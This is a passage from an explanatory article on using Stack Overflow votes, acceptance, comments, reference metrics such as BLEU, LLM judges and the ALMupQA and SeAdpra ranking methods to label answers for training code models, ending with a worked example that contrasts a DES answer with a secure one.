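A trainer can divide each answer's score by its age. An answer with 60 points after six years has 10 points a year, while one with 30 points after two years has 15, so the newer one ranks higher. This is easy to compute but can greatly overrate very new answers, since two points in the first week amount to 104 a year. A trainer can also compare two answers using only the votes cast after both were posted.

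Either method reduces the advantage older answers get from having had more time to collect votes, but still counts votes that people cast because an answer was already accepted or because its code cleared an error message.

### Comments, experts and model judges

Comments can reveal faults that no rule covers, and a language model can read them at little expense. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an answer is correct, since most of the trust-all copies in Chen's largest insecure group had none. Counting comments doesn't help much either, because insecure answers had only slightly more than secure ones (a delta of 0.07 overall and 0.20 for TLS).

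Experts can in principle check anything, but they are expensive and often disagree. Project leaders also have to screen reviewers carefully. Amendola and colleagues tested crowd workers' attention with questions on which Stack Overflow and all the study's language models agreed about the best answer. Excluding workers who failed these questions may also have removed some who had good reasons to disagree with the askers. Using questions with independently verified answers would avoid this problem.

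*StackEval* (2024), by Shah, Genc and Araci of Prosus, Stack Overflow's owner, uses people to check the data and a language model to grade the answers. Its 925 questions date from 2018 to 2023. Each needed at least one upvote and an accepted answer with at least one upvote, which the researchers treated as validation that the answer was correct. They then reviewed the material by hand for clarity, relevance and technical accuracy. They don't report how many accepted answers failed this review, a number that would have directly estimated how often accepted and upvoted answers are wrong.

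In StackEval, a language model compares each new answer with the accepted one and rates it from 0 to 3. Shah and colleagues tested language models as judges on 136 questions for which experts had already rated a model-written answer. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the experts on whether an answer was acceptable 78.3% of the time without the accepted answer and 83.6% with it. Also asking the model to reason first raised agreement to 84.4%, so it still disagreed with the experts on about one answer in six.

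Even that agreement doesn't establish correctness, because the experts also compared the answers with the accepted one and could have missed its faults. Showing the judge the accepted answer may have improved its results partly because the experts had used the same reference.

The team also built StackUnseen, a set of newer questions. GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance rate was 88.0% on the older set and 61.3% on the newer one. The model may have seen some of the older answers in training, but the newer questions may also involve software it didn't know.

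### Closeness to a reference answer

Many researchers grade generated answers by how closely they match a reference, in this case a Stack Overflow answer. A common measure is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It calculates the share of the generated answer's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then takes the geometric mean of these four shares and lowers the result if the generated answer is shorter than the reference.

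Here is a corrected version of the "spike" code, followed by another correct solution:

```python
[col for col in df.columns if 'spike' in col and col != 'spike']
list(filter(lambda c: 'spike' in c and c != 'spike', df.columns))
```

If the first line is the reference and brackets and symbols count as words, the faulty top-scored code matches it in 11 of 11 single words, 9 of 10 pairs, 8 of 9 runs of three and 7 of 8 runs of four. Their mean is 0.91, and the penalty for the code's shorter length lowers the BLEU score to 0.64. The second line is correct but shares no run of three words with the reference, so it scores 0, though some versions of BLEU would give it slightly more.

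The reference answer can also be poor. In *SoTaNa* (2023), researchers used Stack Overflow answers without negative scores as references, so an answer with no votes could qualify. One reference was just `pathinfo()`. A full explanation would score badly against it, and the researchers acknowledged that metrics that compare answers with a reference are limited as measures of quality.

### Methods that combine signals

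*Aligning LLMs through Multi-perspective User Preference Ranking-based Feedback for Programming Question Answering* (2024), by Yang, He and colleagues, describes a training method called ALMupQA. (The lead author, Hongyu Yang, is not the Yang who tested whether snippets run.) It gives each answer a score based on the asker's choice, a vote score and a content score. The asker score is

(*v* − *v*ₐ − *m*) ÷ σ

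where *v* is the answer's votes, *v*ₐ is the accepted answer's votes, and *m* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the votes for all answers to the question. The vote score runs from 0 for the answer with the fewest votes to 1 for the one with the most. The content score is a language model's rating of the text. A weighted sum of the three determines the ranking.

With the formula as printed, the asker's choice can't change this ranking. Suppose three answers have 8, 5 and 2 votes. If the asker accepted the one with 5, the asker scores are −0.8, −2.0 and −3.3. If the asker accepted the one with 8, every score falls by 1.2 and the order stays the same. In effect, the method ranks answers by votes and the model's rating. Acceptance matters only in an earlier stage, when the model learns to imitate accepted answers with more than 100 votes.

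In the ranking stage, the model learns to prefer the top answer to all the others, then the second to those below it, and so on. When the model later answers a question, the system includes the answer to a similar question in the prompt, which is meant to counter outdated knowledge. The paper doesn't describe any check that the added answer is current.

The method raised the BLEU score of Code Llama 7B, a small coding model, from 11.86 to 22.86 out of 100. GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 13.04. But when GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10, Code Llama's average rose only from 7.43 to 7.54 after training. The training seems to have taught the model to write like Stack Overflow much more than it improved the answers.

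In one printed example, GPT-4 rated a wrong answer above a correct one. The question was how to make pip, Python's package installer, reinstall the current version of a package. The original model recommended `--force-reinstall`, which does this, and GPT-4 gave it 8. The trained model recommended `--upgrade`, which doesn't reinstall a package that is already up to date, and GPT-4 gave it 10.

SeAdpra, from *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025), by Yang, Zhao and colleagues, has the same lead author. It ranks answers by similarity to the question and by votes, after reducing the weight of popularity that has built up over time. For each of these attributes, it calculates a distance between every two answers *i* and *j*:

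(*G*ᵢ − *G*ⱼ) × (*T*ᵢ − *T*ⱼ)

*G* is the answer's value on the attribute, and *T* is 1 ÷ log(position + 1), which makes differences near the top of the ranking count more. For votes, *G* is log₁₀(adjusted votes + 1), so going from 9 to 99 adds as much as going from 0 to 9. SeAdpra multiplies the distances for the two attributes and starts with the pairs that are furthest apart, so votes help decide which pairs come first. It then ranks the answers in each pair by their similarity to the question.

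SeAdpra training raised Llama 2 7B's score on PrefHit, the team's own measure of agreement with preferences, from 20.3% to 36.6%. The best competing method reached 33.0% but had a slightly higher BLEU score (15.0 against 14.1). In a separate experiment, removing votes from SeAdpra lowered PrefHit from 34.8% to 29.4%, so votes help a model predict preferences.

Neither ALMupQA nor SeAdpra was evaluated by running the generated code. An on-topic answer with many votes would do well in both rankings even if it recommended DES for encrypting text.

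### One question, several labels

Chen and colleagues describe a question about a fast, simple way to encrypt and decrypt text in Java. The asker accepted a 2011 answer that used DES, which is weak because it has only about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys. A thousand computers that each try a billion keys a second could test them all in 20 hours. Commenters later pointed out the weakness, and in 2013 somebody posted a secure answer.

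The paper doesn't give the answers' scores, so the numbers in the table below are invented. In this example, the DES answer has 60 points after six years and the secure answer has 24 after four. We also assume that both programs work and that nobody criticised the secure answer.

| Basis for the label | DES answer (2011) | Secure answer (2013) | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Accepted | Not accepted | DES |
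| Score (invented) | 60 | 24 | DES |
| Points per year (invented) | 10 | 6 | DES |
| Test that decrypting restores the text | Passes | Passes | Neither |
| Comments | Warn of the weakness | No warning | Secure |
| Rule against DES | Breaks the rule | Passes | Secure |

Adjusting for age would favour the secure answer only if it had more than 40 points. The security rule reverses the label regardless of the votes, so the trainer can use the pair to teach the model to prefer secure code. If both answers had broken a rule, it would be better to drop the pair, because any label would teach the model to prefer one insecure answer to another.

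### When raw votes or acceptance are enough

A trainer who only wants answers that address the question can use the marks with little extra work, but other uses need more.

| Use | Are raw votes or acceptance enough? | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Mostly. Acceptance is decent evidence that the answer helped the asker. | Compare answers to the same question, and don't treat every unaccepted answer as bad. |
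| Clarity | Votes are a rough guide. | Adjust for age, and have reviewers rate a sample. |
| Working code | Enough for a first selection, but not for a test set. | Run tests based on the question. |
| Secure code | No. | Apply security rules, and have experts review a sample of the answers that pass. |
| Current code | No. | Run the code with current library versions and record deprecation warnings. |
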